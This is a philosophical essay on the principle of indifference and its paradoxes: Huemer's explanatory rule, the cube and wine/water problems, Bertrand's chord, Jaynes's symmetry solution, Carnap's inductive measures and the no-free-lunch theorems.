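In Huemer's main example, someone draws a marble from a bag that contains only red, blue or green marbles. If it is red, they make sure a lamp is on. Otherwise, they make sure it is off. If we start with the lamp, "on" and "off" get 1/2 each, so red gets 1/2 and blue and green get 1/4 each. If we start with the marble, each colour gets 1/3, so the lamp has a 1/3 probability of being on. The second answer seems clearly right, and Huemer's rule explains why, since the marble determines the state of the lamp.

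The rule also covers explanations that are not causal. Suppose someone has made a conscious brain and put it into one of four million possible physical states, of which 100,000 are painful, 50,000 are pleasant and the rest are neutral. If we list the three kinds of feeling, pain gets a probability of 1/3. If we list the physical states, which determine the feelings, pain gets 100,000/4,000,000, or 0.025. Huemer thinks the second answer is correct because the physical states explain the feelings, even if we find pain a simpler concept and understand it much better than brain states.

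When we know the mechanism, this way of choosing a list can also explain unequal probabilities. *On the Principle of Indifference* describes a machine that tosses a coin at one of ten speeds, starting with either side up. With a symmetrical coin, ten of the twenty possible tosses land heads and ten land tails. If we weight the coin so that exactly one toss that landed tails now lands heads, the probability of heads becomes 11/20. But we need to know how the machine works to list the tosses, and enough physics to work out how each one lands.

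The rule's answer for the box depends on how the object got there. If a packer first chose between a shelf of spoons and a shelf of balls, and picked a colour only after choosing the balls, the spoon gets 1/2. If the packer took one object from a tray that held one spoon and three balls, the spoon gets 1/4. A person who knows only the possible contents doesn't know which happened and can't work it out from the descriptions. A narrower property can be more basic than a broader one, since something may be red because it is scarlet, but a ball is not a ball because it is red.

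The marble example doesn't show this difficulty because its three colours are interchangeable, unlike a spoon and three balls. We don't know how many marbles of each colour were in the bag or how they were arranged, and these facts are more basic than the draw. But nothing we know about them favours red over blue or green, so the probability of each colour is still 1/3.

Huemer accepts that we often don't know which level is most basic. He suggests we use the most basic one we are aware of, and if we later discover a deeper one, change our credences to what they would have been had we known about it from the start. This is reasonable advice for someone with limited knowledge, but it means two people with the same evidence can have different credences because one has thought of an explanation the other has not.

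When the explanation is in dispute, Huemer would apply the principle to the competing theories first. Smithson's *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism* recounts one of Huemer's examples, in which psychologists have found a correlation between people's emotions and their political beliefs. The emotions may cause the beliefs, the beliefs may cause the emotions, or the correlation may be a coincidence. Each theory gets a probability of 1/3, and we then apply the principle again within each theory to whatever it treats as basic.

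If we apply the principle to the ways of packing the box instead of its contents, the answer still depends on how we list the options. If each of the two ways gets 1/2, our credence in a spoon is 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 3/8. But we could also split the first way in two, by whether the packer chose the shelf by tossing a coin or by asking a passer-by. If these two and the tray each get 1/3, our credence in a spoon is 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/4 = 5/12.

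Smithson illustrates this objection with three theories about laws of nature. The laws might determine every event, determine only the probabilities of events, or merely summarize what happens. Huemer gives each theory a probability of 1/3. But if we first ask whether laws are mere summaries or something more, and divide the probability equally at each step, the summary theory gets 1/2 and the other two get 1/4 each. Neither list of options is more basic than the other, so Huemer's rule doesn't determine which one to use.

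Smithson considers adding a requirement of symmetry. We could use a list if its options were as specific as possible at the chosen level, or if each divided into the same number of such options. The four suits would pass, because each contains thirteen cards, but "the three of clubs" and "any other card" would fail. If the four items were the right level, the spoon in the box would get a probability of 1/4. But the requirement doesn't specify the right level. Even a playing card can be in many different microscopic physical states. Smithson thinks we can ignore these because we know that a standard pack has one card of each type, but a person with no evidence wouldn't know that either. He finds no list of the theories about laws that is symmetrical in the right way.

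We may be able to know some facts about explanation without evidence, and according to Smithson, Huemer grants that his approach requires this. For example, we plausibly don't need to examine a machine to know that its parts help explain what the whole does. But we can't work out by reflection alone whether the packer used shelves or a tray.

### What the evidence has to supply

Norton objects that restricting the principle to cases that meet some condition doesn't tell us what to do when we don't know whether the condition holds. He argues that complete ignorance can't be represented by a probability distribution, so there is no need to choose a list of options. On his view, a completely ignorant person would believe "a red ball" and "a ball" to the same degree.

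In *Principles of Indifference*, Eva objects that this leads to bad bets. Suppose we can have a free ticket that pays a million dollars if the box holds a red ball, or pay a cent for a ticket that pays the same if it holds a ball of any colour. The second ticket wins whenever the first does, and in two other cases. Yet if we are equally confident in the two claims, we should not pay even a cent for the better ticket. Eva concludes that an ignorant person should sometimes make no comparison between two claims, instead of being equally confident in both. Any theory that treats "a red ball" as less probable than "a ball" can avoid the bad bet. All three rows of the table do this, so the bet doesn't help us choose between them.

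The philosopher Bas van Fraassen considers it settled that no purely logical rule, including the principle of indifference, can determine unique probabilities. The repairs support him in the case of the box, since each needs information that a list of its possible contents doesn't provide. But they also show what kind of information would be enough. If we saw the packer reach into a well-mixed tray without looking, we would have good reason to give each of the four items a probability of 1/4. If we saw the packer toss a fair coin to choose between the shelves, we would have equally good reason to give the spoon 1/2. Equal probabilities are defensible in both cases because we have evidence about which options are equally likely.

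Without such evidence, the list is an assumption, and anyone who uses it needs a reason for choosing it over the others. Sometimes the choice of list makes no practical difference. The first option, worth 8 for a spoon and 2 for a ball, is better than the second, worth 1 and 7, if our credence in a spoon is above 5/12, and worse if it is below. Listing the items gives a credence of 1/4 and averaging over the shelves and the tray gives 3/8, so the second option is better either way. But listing the kinds gives 1/2, which makes the first option better. Someone who chooses the first option because "spoon" and "ball" are equally probable therefore has to explain why those are the right two possibilities to compare.

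## Equal probability over continuous quantities

A person who knows nothing about the object in a box has to choose a list of possible objects, but nobody could list every possible value of an unknown length, because there are infinitely many. If every value had the same positive probability, the total would be infinite. The principle of indifference therefore gives equal probability to intervals of equal width, as it did with the arrival time of the bus.

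We can measure which intervals of a quantity are equal, but we can usually describe the same unknown thing with several quantities, and intervals that are equal for one are often unequal for another.

### A cube of unknown size

A workshop has made a cube. We know its side is between 0 and 1 metre long, and we want to know how likely the side is to be at most half a metre.

If we apply the principle to the side, the probability that the side is at most 1/2 metre is 1/2. But we could also apply it to the area of a face, which is between 0 and 1 square metre. The side is at most 1/2 metre exactly when this area is at most 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 square metre, so the probability is now 1/4. We could also apply it to the volume, which is between 0 and 1 cubic metre. The volume must then be at most 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8 cubic metre, so the probability is 1/8.

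| Uniform quantity | Probability that the side is at most 0.5 m | Side that the cube is equally likely to exceed or not | Expected volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | 1/2 | 0.50 m | 0.25 m³ |
| Area of a face | 1/4 | 0.71 m | 0.40 m³ |
| Volume | 1/8 | 0.79 m | 0.50 m³ |

These differences matter in practice, because someone buying concrete for the cube would expect to need twice as much if its volume is uniformly distributed as if its side length is.

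The answers conflict because squaring and cubing stretch some parts of a range more than others. If the side is uniform between 0 and 1, the area is below 0.25 with probability 0.5, because the side is then below 0.5. The area is above 0.75 with probability only 0.134, because the side must then be between 0.866 and 1. These two intervals of area are equally long but have different probabilities, so the area can't be uniform too.

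The *density* of a distribution at a value is the probability per unit of length around that value, so a uniform distribution has the same density everywhere. If y is a function of x, the density of y is the density of x divided by the steepness of the function at that point. For a side x with uniform density 1 and area y = x², the steepness is 2x, so the density of the area is 1/(2x). This is 2.5 at a side of 0.2 and 0.5 at a side of 1, so the area is not uniformly distributed. A uniform distribution stays uniform only if the steepness is constant, so the function must be a straight line, as it is when converting metres to feet or Celsius to Fahrenheit.

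Shackel (2007) makes this dependence explicit in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*. To apply the principle to a continuous range, we need a *measure*, which is a rule for how large each set of possibilities is. The probability of a set is then its size divided by the size of the whole range, so sets of equal size get equal probability. The principle does not supply the measure, so we have to choose one.

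Huemer's advice to start with the quantity that explains the others would help if we knew how the workshop makes its cubes. The side explains the volume if the maker sets a saw to some length, but the volume explains the side if the maker weighs out clay and presses it into a cube. The range of possible sizes is the same for both methods.

### Wine and water

With the cube, we might argue that length is a simpler idea than volume. The mathematician Richard von Mises, who defined probability by frequency, used an example that makes such a reply harder. A glass holds a mixture of wine and water, with at least a third as much wine as water and at most three times as much. What is the probability that there is at most twice as much wine as water?

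The ratio of wine to water lies between 1/3 and 3, a range of length 8/3. There is at most twice as much wine as water when this ratio is between 1/3 and 2, an interval of length 5/3. If the ratio is uniformly distributed, the probability is therefore 5/3 divided by 8/3, which is 5/8. But the ratio of water to wine also lies between 1/3 and 3, and the same condition holds when this second ratio is between 1/2 and 3, an interval of length 5/2. If the second ratio is uniformly distributed instead, the probability is 5/2 divided by 8/3, which is 15/16. The two ratios differ only in which liquid we name first, so neither seems simpler.

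Burock (2005), in *Indifference, Sample Space, and the Wine/Water Paradox*, credits Mikkelson with the first solution and adds several others. One natural solution starts from the amounts of liquid instead of their ratio. Suppose the glass holds a litre. The amount of wine is then between 250 and 750 millilitres, and there is at most twice as much wine as water when the wine is at most about 667 millilitres. That covers about 417 of the 500 millilitres in the range, so if the amount of wine is uniform, the probability is 5/6. Starting with the water gives the same answer, because the amount of water is a litre minus the amount of wine, so if one is uniform, the other is too.

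This treats the liquids alike and avoids the contradiction, but it assumes that the total was fixed before anyone decided how much of each liquid to use. If a barman had poured 200 millilitres of water and added an unknown amount of wine, that amount would lie between 67 and 600 millilitres, and a uniform distribution over it would give 5/8. If he had started with 200 millilitres of wine and added an unknown amount of water, the answer would be 15/16. So each original answer is natural for one way of mixing the drink, and we don't know how the barman mixed it.

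Burock concludes that a probability has no meaning apart from the sample space (the set of possibilities) that contains the event. This is mathematically right, because a probability can't be assigned until the set of possibilities is defined. But the person holding the glass still needs to know which set to use, and the principle was supposed to help someone who knows as little as they do.

### Bertrand's chord

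The best-known case comes from the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand (1822–1900). A chord is a straight line that joins two points on a circle. Bertrand asked for the probability that a chord drawn at random is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle.

If the circle has a radius of 1, each side of the triangle is 1/2 from the centre. Chords farther from the centre are shorter, so a chord is longer than a side exactly when it is less than 1/2 from the centre. Bertrand described three ways to work out the probability.

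One way to choose the chord is to fix one endpoint and pick the chord's direction at random. Its angle is then uniform between 0 and 180 degrees, measured from the tangent, the line that just touches the circle at that endpoint. With a corner of the triangle at the same point, the chord is longer than a side if it runs between the two sides that meet there, at an angle between 60 and 120 degrees. The probability is therefore 60/180 = 1/3.

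*By radius.* A chord with a fixed direction crosses the radius perpendicular to it at some point. The chord is longer than the side of the inscribed triangle if that point is in the inner half of the radius. If the point is uniformly distributed along the radius, the probability is 1/2.

*By midpoint.* Every point in the circle except the centre is the midpoint of exactly one chord. The chord is longer than the side exactly when its midpoint falls inside a smaller concentric circle of radius 1/2. The smaller circle has a quarter of the larger circle's area, so if the midpoint is uniformly distributed over the larger circle, the probability is 1/4.

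*Bertrand's Paradox*, a passage from an MIT textbook, shows that we can describe the chord in all three calculations by its direction and its distance from the centre. The direction is uniformly distributed in each, and only the distribution of the distance differs.

| Method | What is uniform | Probability of passing within x of the centre | Probability of a longer chord (x = 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
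| Endpoint | Angle at the rim | (2/π) × arcsin x | 1/3 |
| Radius | Distance from the centre | x | 1/2 |
| Midpoint | Position of the midpoint by area | x² | 1/4 |

The chord problem therefore has the same structure as the cube problem. The chord's distance from the centre is not a linear function of the angle, and the area within that distance grows with its square, so at most one of angle, distance and area can be uniformly distributed.

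Some critics think Bertrand's methods don't answer his question. In *Bertrand's paradox revisited*, Rowbottom (2013) uses an analogy with cutting a cake to argue that none of them covers all possible chords. The endpoint method includes only chords from one point, and the radius method only chords in one direction. But we can choose the starting point or the direction at random too. Since a circle looks the same from every side, the proportion of longer chords is the same for each starting point and each direction, so the answers don't change. Rowbottom thinks the objection makes the paradox harder to solve, and so doesn't help defenders of the principle.

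Shackel would rule out the midpoint method because all diameters share one midpoint, and a single point has no area, so the method gives the set of diameters a probability of 0. But the other methods also give it a probability of 0, since a chord is a diameter only if its distance is exactly 0 or its angle exactly 90 degrees. *Failure and Uses of Jaynes’ Principle of Transformation Groups* (Drory, 2015) avoids the difficulty by asking only about chords that are not diameters, and gets the same three answers. Even if Shackel were right to reject 1/4, we would still have to choose between 1/3 and 1/2.

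### Jaynes's solution by symmetry

Bertrand called the question ill-posed and concluded that the principle doesn't apply to infinitely many possibilities. Shackel points out that "ill-posed" can mean either that a question is definite but has no unique answer, like a pair of equations with infinitely many solutions, or that it is too vague or ambiguous to identify a single problem. Only the first kind counts against the principle, because nobody expects it to give an answer when the question isn't fully specified. Shackel therefore sees two ways to defend the principle. One is to show that the question does have a unique answer, which he calls well-posing. The other is to show that it is really several questions, each with its own answer, which he calls the distinction strategy.

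Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, tried to show that Bertrand's problem has a unique answer. He thought that rejecting the principle of indifference would mean giving up a method that had worked in physics. Physicists who know only the density and energy of a gas have to make assumptions about how its molecules move before they can predict its viscosity. They used the principle to choose those assumptions, and their predictions were correct.

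Jaynes asks us to imagine tossing long straws onto a circle. He argues that if the question has a definite answer, it can't depend on which way the observer is facing, how large the circle is or exactly where it lies, because the question doesn't specify any of these. He justifies this with the consistency rule that people with the same information about two problems should assign the same probabilities in both. Jaynes therefore looks for a probability distribution that stays the same under every change that turns the problem into an equivalent one. These changes form a *transformation group*, a set of changes, such as all rotations, that we can combine and undo.

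The first requirement is rotational symmetry. Two observers who face in different directions have the same information, so the distribution can't favour any direction. This requirement doesn't determine the distance from the centre, and all three of Bertrand's methods satisfy it.

Next, suppose the size of the circle makes no difference. Let F(x) be the probability that a straw which crosses the circle passes within a fraction x of the radius from the centre. Draw a second circle with the same centre, half as wide. A straw passes within a quarter of the large radius if it crosses the small circle and passes within half of the small radius. The probability of crossing the small circle is F(1/2). Among straws that cross it, the probability of passing within half of its radius is also F(1/2), because size makes no difference. So F(1/4) must be F(1/2) squared. The same reasoning for other sizes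 gives F(xy) = F(x) × F(y), and the solutions have the form F(x) = x^q, where q is a positive number.

The endpoint method fails this test. It gives F(1/2) = 1/3, so F(1/4) should be 1/9, or 0.111, but the formula in the table gives 0.161. If we used the method on the large circle, the probability of a longer chord in the small one would be 0.48 instead of 1/3. The radius method passes with q = 1 and the midpoint method with q = 2. But the probability of a longer chord is (1/2)^q, so scaling alone allows any answer between 0 and 1.

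Jaynes determines q by requiring that the circle's position not affect the probabilities. Suppose two observers use circles of radius 1, with centres 0.4 apart, and consider straws at right angles to the line between the centres. Straws that pass between 0.1 and 0.2 from the first centre, on the side away from the second, pass between 0.5 and 0.6 from the second centre. Both observers must give these straws the same probability. With q = 2, the first observer gives them 0.2² − 0.1² = 0.03 and the second gives them 0.6² − 0.5² = 0.11. With q = 1, both give them 0.1. Moving the circle adds to or subtracts from the distance, so equal intervals of distance must have equal probability. This is true only if q = 1, and the probability of a longer chord is then 1/2.

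Jaynes also tested the result with Charles Tyler by tossing broom straws from a standing position onto a circle five inches wide. The chord lengths from 128 successful tosses closely matched his prediction. He accepted that ignorance alone doesn't make events happen equally often, and that a very precise machine could produce any distribution of lengths. But any other distribution would have to differ between neighbouring circles, and someone who can't be sure of hitting a circle doesn't have the aim to produce such differences.

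This is a good explanation of why clumsy straw-tossers get 1/2. It is less clear that it answers Bertrand's question, which doesn't mention straws.

### What stays fixed when the circle moves

Shackel's main objection is that the translation step compares a chord in one circle with a chord on the same line in another. The comparison makes sense if a straw lies across both circles, but Bertrand asked about a chord of any circle, without supposing that the line continues into other circles. Jaynes thought that picturing straws did "no violence to the problem", but Shackel replies that it replaces a general question with a special case.

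Drory also argues that the same three symmetries can lead to each of Bertrand's three answers, depending on how we select the chord. Suppose we fix a pointer to the centre of a hoop, spin it twice, and draw a chord between the two points on the hoop where it stops. If every stopping point is equally likely, the probability that the chord is longer than the side of the inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3. It stays at 1/3 if we turn the hoop, move it or use a larger one. If we instead drop a grain of sand that is equally likely to land anywhere inside the hoop, and draw the chord whose midpoint is the grain, the probability is 1/4, and it also stays the same under all three changes.

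Jaynes would reject these distributions because they would not fit straws scattered over several circles. But the pointer moves with the hoop, so nobody expects its chords in one hoop to continue as chords of another. Both people can accept that the circle's size and position make no difference. They disagree about which chord in the new circle corresponds to a given chord in the old one. For straws, it is the chord on the same line, and for the pointer, the chord between the same two marks on the hoop.

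Drory therefore thinks that Jaynes's experiment doesn't confirm an abstract solution. The mathematics describes the tossing of straws, so tossing straws unsurprisingly gives the result it predicts. Drory also reports his own experiment, which agrees with a different answer derived from symmetry. Jaynes's conclusion also depends on his starting assumption that the problem has a definite solution. He works out what that solution must be like, so a critic who doubts that one exists can accept the rest of his reasoning without accepting the conclusion.

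*Brentano's Solution to Bertrand's Paradox* (Shackel, 2024) examines manuscripts in which the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano defended a different answer, 1/4. Brentano thought the radius method undercounted short chords. As the radius sweeps around the circle, points on its outer half travel three times as far on average as points on its inner half, so he counted the shorter chords three times. This changes the odds of a longer chord from 1:1 to 1:3, a probability of 1/4. But when Shackel applies the same correction to the endpoint method, the odds change from 1:2 to 1:6, which gives 1/7. Brentano had used a smaller correction there, which gives 1/4 again, but he didn't explain where it came from.

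Shackel and Rowbottom argue in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Maximum Entropy Principle* that maximising entropy handles Bertrand's chord paradox no better than the principle of indifference does, and that it creates a new paradox.

### One question or several

Louis Marinoff took the other approach in 1994. According to Shackel, he thought Bertrand had left out the procedure for choosing the chord. Marinoff distinguished seven questions, which involved procedures on the circumference, inside the circle or outside it, and allowed that there might be infinitely many. He solved each by applying the principle to the relevant quantity, and the solutions differ because they answer different questions.

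This answers Bertrand's claim that the principle can never apply to infinitely many possibilities. If we know that someone spun a well-made pointer, we can reasonably give equal probability to equal angles. But van Fraassen objected that we no longer need the principle if the question has to specify which quantity is uniform. The principle was supposed to turn an incomplete description into a definite probability. Marinoff could reply that using a uniform distribution already applies the principle, but then we have to make the difficult choice of which quantity is uniform before we can apply it.

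Shackel adds that we may also be ignorant of which procedure someone used. Under a principle for handling ignorance, we should then spread our credence over the procedures too, an idea he calls *meta-indifference*. If we gave each of Bertrand's three methods a probability of 1/3, our credence in a longer chord would be (1/3 + 1/2 + 1/4)/3 = 13/36, or about 0.361.

But there are infinitely many possible distributions over chords, not just three, and there is no obvious way to spread our credence equally over them. Even if we consider only the distributions that satisfy Jaynes's scaling requirement and have q between 1 and 2, the average probability of a longer chord depends on which quantity we treat as uniform. If q is uniformly distributed, the average is 0.361. We could also describe the same distributions by the probability they give to a longer chord, which lies between 1/4 and 1/2. If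 that probability is uniformly distributed, the average is 0.375. This is the cube problem again, with distributions in place of cubes, and Shackel thinks moving up another level would only repeat it.

I would not go as far as Shackel in calling the distinction strategy refuted.

Someone can consistently hold that "at random" means nothing until we name a procedure, and Shackel grants that the argument becomes finely balanced here. But that view implies that the principle gives no answer to a person who has heard only Bertrand's question.

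### Changing the labels

Gyenis and Rédei (2015), in *Defusing Bertrand's paradox*, argue that the paradox shows the failure of *labelling invariance* and doesn't threaten the principle of indifference. Labelling invariance is roughly the idea that equal probabilities should stay equal after we rename the possibilities.

If we replace the numbers on a die with six colours, a uniform distribution over the numbers becomes a uniform distribution over the colours. With the cube, we can relabel each side length by the area of a face, so that a length of 0.5 becomes an area of 0.25. If the side length is uniformly distributed, the probability that the length is at most 0.5 is 1/2, and so is the probability that the area is at most 0.25, because these are the same event. The probability changes only if we replace that distribution with a uniform distribution over areas. Gyenis and Rédei therefore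 deny that labels affect the probabilities of events.

This explains why scientists can change variables without contradicting themselves. They choose a distribution that suits what they are studying and convert it whenever they change variables. But someone without a distribution still has to decide whether to assign equal probabilities over the side or the area. Gyenis and Rédei argue that no version of the principle can guarantee accurate descriptions or successful predictions.

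In 2007 Shackel concluded that the paradox refuted the general principle, as long as we keep the standard rules for adding infinitely many probabilities. In his later paper on Brentano, he calls the principle a necessary truth. He argues that if we had no more reason to expect one card than another from a shuffled pack, it would make no sense for them to have different probabilities. The chord problem is a paradox because a principle that seems necessarily true implies that 1/3, 1/2 and 1/4 are equal.

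In his book *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, Shackel (2024) considers four kinds of solution and calls symmetry "the forlorn hope". He proposes using a more general principle about knowledge to limit where the principle of indifference applies, a solution he describes as being in the spirit of Bertrand. Such a limit could keep equal probabilities for the shuffled pack without requiring them for the chord. The principle would then avoid contradiction, but it would no longer cover every case of equal ignorance.

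### What a symmetry has to assume

Solving a problem by symmetry requires assuming that certain changes leave the problem the same, and specifying which possibilities correspond before and after each change. Applying the method to the cube shows how substantial these assumptions can be.

Suppose we think our credences shouldn't depend on whether we measure in metres, feet or any other unit. Changing the unit multiplies every length by the same number, so intervals with the same ratio between their ends, such as 0.1 to 0.2 and 0.5 to 1, must have the same probability. This makes the logarithm of the side uniform. The logarithm of the area is twice the logarithm of the side, and the logarithm of the volume is three times it, so all three logarithms can be uniform together. This removes the contradiction between side, area and volume.

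This doesn't work for a side between 0 and 1 metre. The intervals from 1/2 to 1, from 1/4 to 1/2, from 1/8 to 1/4 and so on would all need the same probability, and because there are infinitely many of them, their probabilities can't add up to 1. Assuming a smallest possible side solves this, but the answer then depends on the length we choose. The probability that the side is at most half a metre is 0.70 if the smallest side is 10 centimetres, 0.85 if it is 1 centimetre and 0.90 if it is 1 millimetre. Knowing these limits also gives us information about the cube's scale, which makes it harder to argue that scale shouldn't matter.

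In the wine and water problem, the obvious symmetry is that swapping the two liquids should make no difference. This rules out both 5/8 and 15/16, since each comes from favouring one ratio over its inverse. But it doesn't determine the answer, because more than one distribution treats the liquids alike. If the share of wine in a fixed total is uniform, the probability is 5/6, or about 0.83. If the logarithm of the ratio is uniform, it is about 0.82. We could choose the logarithm by also requiring that measuring the wine and the water in different units from each other make no difference, but someone who knows that the barman filled a litre glass has no reason to accept this. Shackel notes that Jaynes himself didn't see how to apply his method to von Mises's problem.

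The numerical difference is small here, but with the chord it is between 1/4 and 1/2. A person who watches the straws fall can see that the tosser ignores where the circle is, and so has a reason to compare chords that lie on the same line. Someone who sees only the finished chord doesn't know whether it came from a straw, a pointer or a grain of sand. To use Jaynes's symmetry, they would have to assume that the lines were placed independently of the circle, and nothing in Bertrand's question supports that assumption.

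## Equal probability over whole functions and learning from experience

Someone who sees one chord can't tell whether it was made with a straw, a pointer or a grain of sand. A few hundred chords made the same way would probably reveal the method, because the three methods produce long chords at different rates. But the person can learn from those chords only if their starting credences allow it, and some ways of assigning equal credences prevent it.

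### Ten tosses of a coin

Suppose a person who knows nothing about a coin is about to see ten tosses. There are 1,024 possible sequences of heads and tails, and if all are equally likely, each has a probability of 1/1,024. The first nine tosses land heads. Only two sequences fit this result, one ending in heads and one ending in tails. They are still equally likely, so the person's credence that the tenth toss will land heads is 1/2. It would also have been 1/2 after any other result of the first nine tosses.

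Now suppose the person gives equal probability to each possible number of heads, from 0 to 10, so each number gets 1/11. Only one sequence has ten heads, so it gets the whole 1/11. Ten sequences have nine heads, so each gets 1/110, including the one with the tail at the end. After nine heads, a tenth head is therefore ten times as probable as a tail, so the person's credence in it is 10/11.

This is an instance of Laplace's *rule of succession*. After s successes in n trials, the rule gives a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) that the next trial succeeds. Laplace derived it from a uniform prior over the chance of success, which makes every number of successes in n trials equally likely.

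Both people applied the principle of indifference and started with a credence of 1/2 in heads on the first toss. But the first person has the same credences as someone who is certain that the coin is fair and that the tosses don't affect each other. Over 1,000 tosses, this person is 99.9 per cent sure of getting between 450 and 550 heads. The second person's credence in that result is 101/1,001, or about 10 per cent.

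The second person also had to choose what to treat as uniform. If the square of the chance of heads were uniform instead, the credence in heads would be 2/3 on the first toss and 11/12 after nine heads. The gap between 11/12 and 10/11 is much smaller than that between 2/3 and 1/2, because both distributions are updated on the tosses. With equal probability over sequences, the credence in heads stays at 1/2 however many tosses the person sees.

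### Carnap's two measures

In *On Inductive Logic* (1945), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap compared two ways to assign probabilities before any observation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* likens such assignments to the credences of an agent who has not yet learned anything.

A *state-description* specifies which properties each individual has. A *structure-description* specifies only how many individuals have each combination of properties. With three birds and one property, "black", there are eight state-descriptions but only four structure-descriptions, since zero, one, two or three of the birds may be black. Carnap's first measure gives equal probability to every state-description. His second gives equal probability to every structure-description, then divides that probability equally among the state-descriptions that fit it.

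Carnap thought the first measure looked at least as plausible as the second, since we seem to have no reason, before experience, to favour one complete description over another. He rejected it because adopting it would mean never letting past experience affect our expectations. Suppose there are 101 individuals and the first hundred all have some property. On the first measure, the probability that the last one has it is 1/2, the same as if only fifty of them had it, or none. The second measure gives 101/102 after a hundred positive cases, in agreement with Laplace.

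He did not claim that indifference justified the second measure, because he thought the principle led to contradictions and we should abandon it. He saw compelling reasons to treat individuals alike, which both measures do. Structures, however, differ in obvious ways. For example, "all three birds are black" fits one state-description, while "exactly two are black" fits three. He thought only the second measure's consequences could justify choosing it.

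Those consequences are better than the first measure's, but they depend on the language's vocabulary. Suppose the language has two properties, "black" and "large". These make four combinations. "Black" covers two of them, and "black and large" covers one. If s1 of s observed individuals have a property that covers w of k combinations, Carnap's formula gives a probability of (s1 + w)/(s + k) that the next individual has it. Before any observation, this is 1/2 for "black" and 1/4 for "black and large". Laplace's rule would give 1/2 to both, which is the mistake in Keynes's example of the red book.

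But suppose we see nine birds, all black, and don't record anything else about them. If "black" is the only property in our language, the next bird is black with probability 10/11, or 0.91. If we add "large", the probability falls to 11/13, or 0.85. With ten properties there are 1,024 combinations, 512 of which include "black", and the probability falls to 521/1,033, or 0.504. The nine black birds now barely raise the probability above 1/2, although we have only added words for properties we didn't check.

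Rubin and Suppes found another problem, which arises when the language describes relations between individuals. Suppose the only relation is "admires" and the only people are Ann and Bo. There are ten structures, and both people admire themselves in three of them, so the probability that both do is 3/10. If there is a third person, there are 104 structures, and the probability that Ann and Bo both admire themselves falls to 7/26, or about 0.27. It is hard to see why the existence of a third person should be evidence about whether Ann and Bo admire themselves.

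The second measure also gives low probabilities to general laws about large populations. If the first s of N birds are black, the probability that all N are black is (s + 1)/(N + 1). If we have observed 100 birds out of a million and all were black, this is about 1 in 10,000. For any fixed s, the probability approaches 0 as N grows, so no finite number of black birds could give us any confidence that all birds are black in a universe with infinitely many birds.

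Carnap later described a range of measures that includes both of these. For a single property, each measure works as if we had already seen some number of imaginary cases, half of them positive. Two imaginary cases give the rule of succession, and as the number grows, real cases matter less.

| Imaginary cases | After 3 heads in 3 tosses | After 9 in 9 | After 90 in 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
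| 2 (rule of succession) | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Unlimited (all sequences equal) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Carnap considered certainty after three cases hardly acceptable, which excludes the first row. But the symmetry between heads and tails doesn't determine whether to use two imaginary cases or twenty, because every row has that symmetry.

### No free lunch

A *function* assigns an output to each input. A sequence of tosses is a function that assigns heads or tails to each position. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove by counting that the coin result holds for any function with finitely many inputs and outputs. If all functions are equally likely and there are k possible outputs, each output still has probability 1/k at every input we haven't observed.

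In their example, the inputs and outputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 18, and we learn that the function gives 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. Of the 19¹⁶ functions that fit these observations, 19¹⁵ give each possible output for 0. Under a uniform prior over functions, the probability that the function gives 0 for 0 is therefore 1/19, the same as the probability that it gives 7, although most people would guess 0.

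The no-free-lunch theorem in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) applies this to search. A search algorithm tries points one at a time, using the values it has found to choose the next point. Suppose there are finitely many points and possible values, and no algorithm tries the same point twice. If every function from points to values is equally probable, any two algorithms are equally likely to find any given series of values. They therefore have the same average performance by any measure that depends only on the values found.

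For example, suppose a walker in thick fog is looking for the highest spot on a moor. On a real moor, walking uphill makes sense. But if every assignment of heights to spots is equally likely, the heights she has measured give no information about those she hasn't, and she would do just as well by walking downhill. Wolpert and Macready note that we can read the theorem as a claim about performance under a uniform prior over functions.

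A similar result holds for prediction. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, imagine guessing each morning whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty. Over three days, there are eight possible histories. Someone who always guesses "tasty" makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two in three and three in one. Any other rule, such as guessing the opposite of yesterday's result, gives the same four counts, though the mistakes fall in different histories. If the histories are equally likely, every rule is wrong half the time on average.

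The search result also holds for some smaller sets of functions. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions* (Igel and Toussaint, 2004) shows that if we give equal weight to every function in a finite set, all search algorithms perform equally well exactly when the set is *closed under permutation*, meaning that moving the values around among the points always produces another function in the set. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be under any of a hundred flowerpots. Finding one pot empty teaches us something, because it raises the probability for each of the others from 1/100 to 1/99, but it raises them all equally, so no order of searching is better than another. A set of gently sloping landscapes isn't closed under permutation, because shuffling their heights would usually produce cliffs.

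### Ignorance or a belief in disorder

The theorem is mathematically proven, so the dispute is over its assumption of a uniform distribution. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite an early criticism by Rao and colleagues, who wrote that treating all classifications of unseen cases as equally likely defines a random universe "in which learning is impossible". *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives the example of a sky that people have classified as blue for a thousand years. Under a uniform distribution over its possible colours at each time, the sky is just as likely to be green tomorrow as blue.

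*Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) points out that a uniform prior over functions puts nearly all its weight on functions that are almost random. This is because there are far fewer short computer programs than long sequences. For example, fewer than one in a million sequences of 1,000 coin tosses can be produced by a program more than 20 binary digits shorter than the sequence. A person who gives all sequences equal probability is therefore nearly certain that the tosses have no pattern that would allow a much shorter description.

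According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, Wolpert defended the uniform distribution in 1996 by arguing that a non-uniform distribution could favour any algorithm as easily as any other. If we average over all possible distributions, the algorithms again perform equally well. So he thought the uniform distribution was the average case, and that anyone who claims their algorithm is better has to justify a different distribution.

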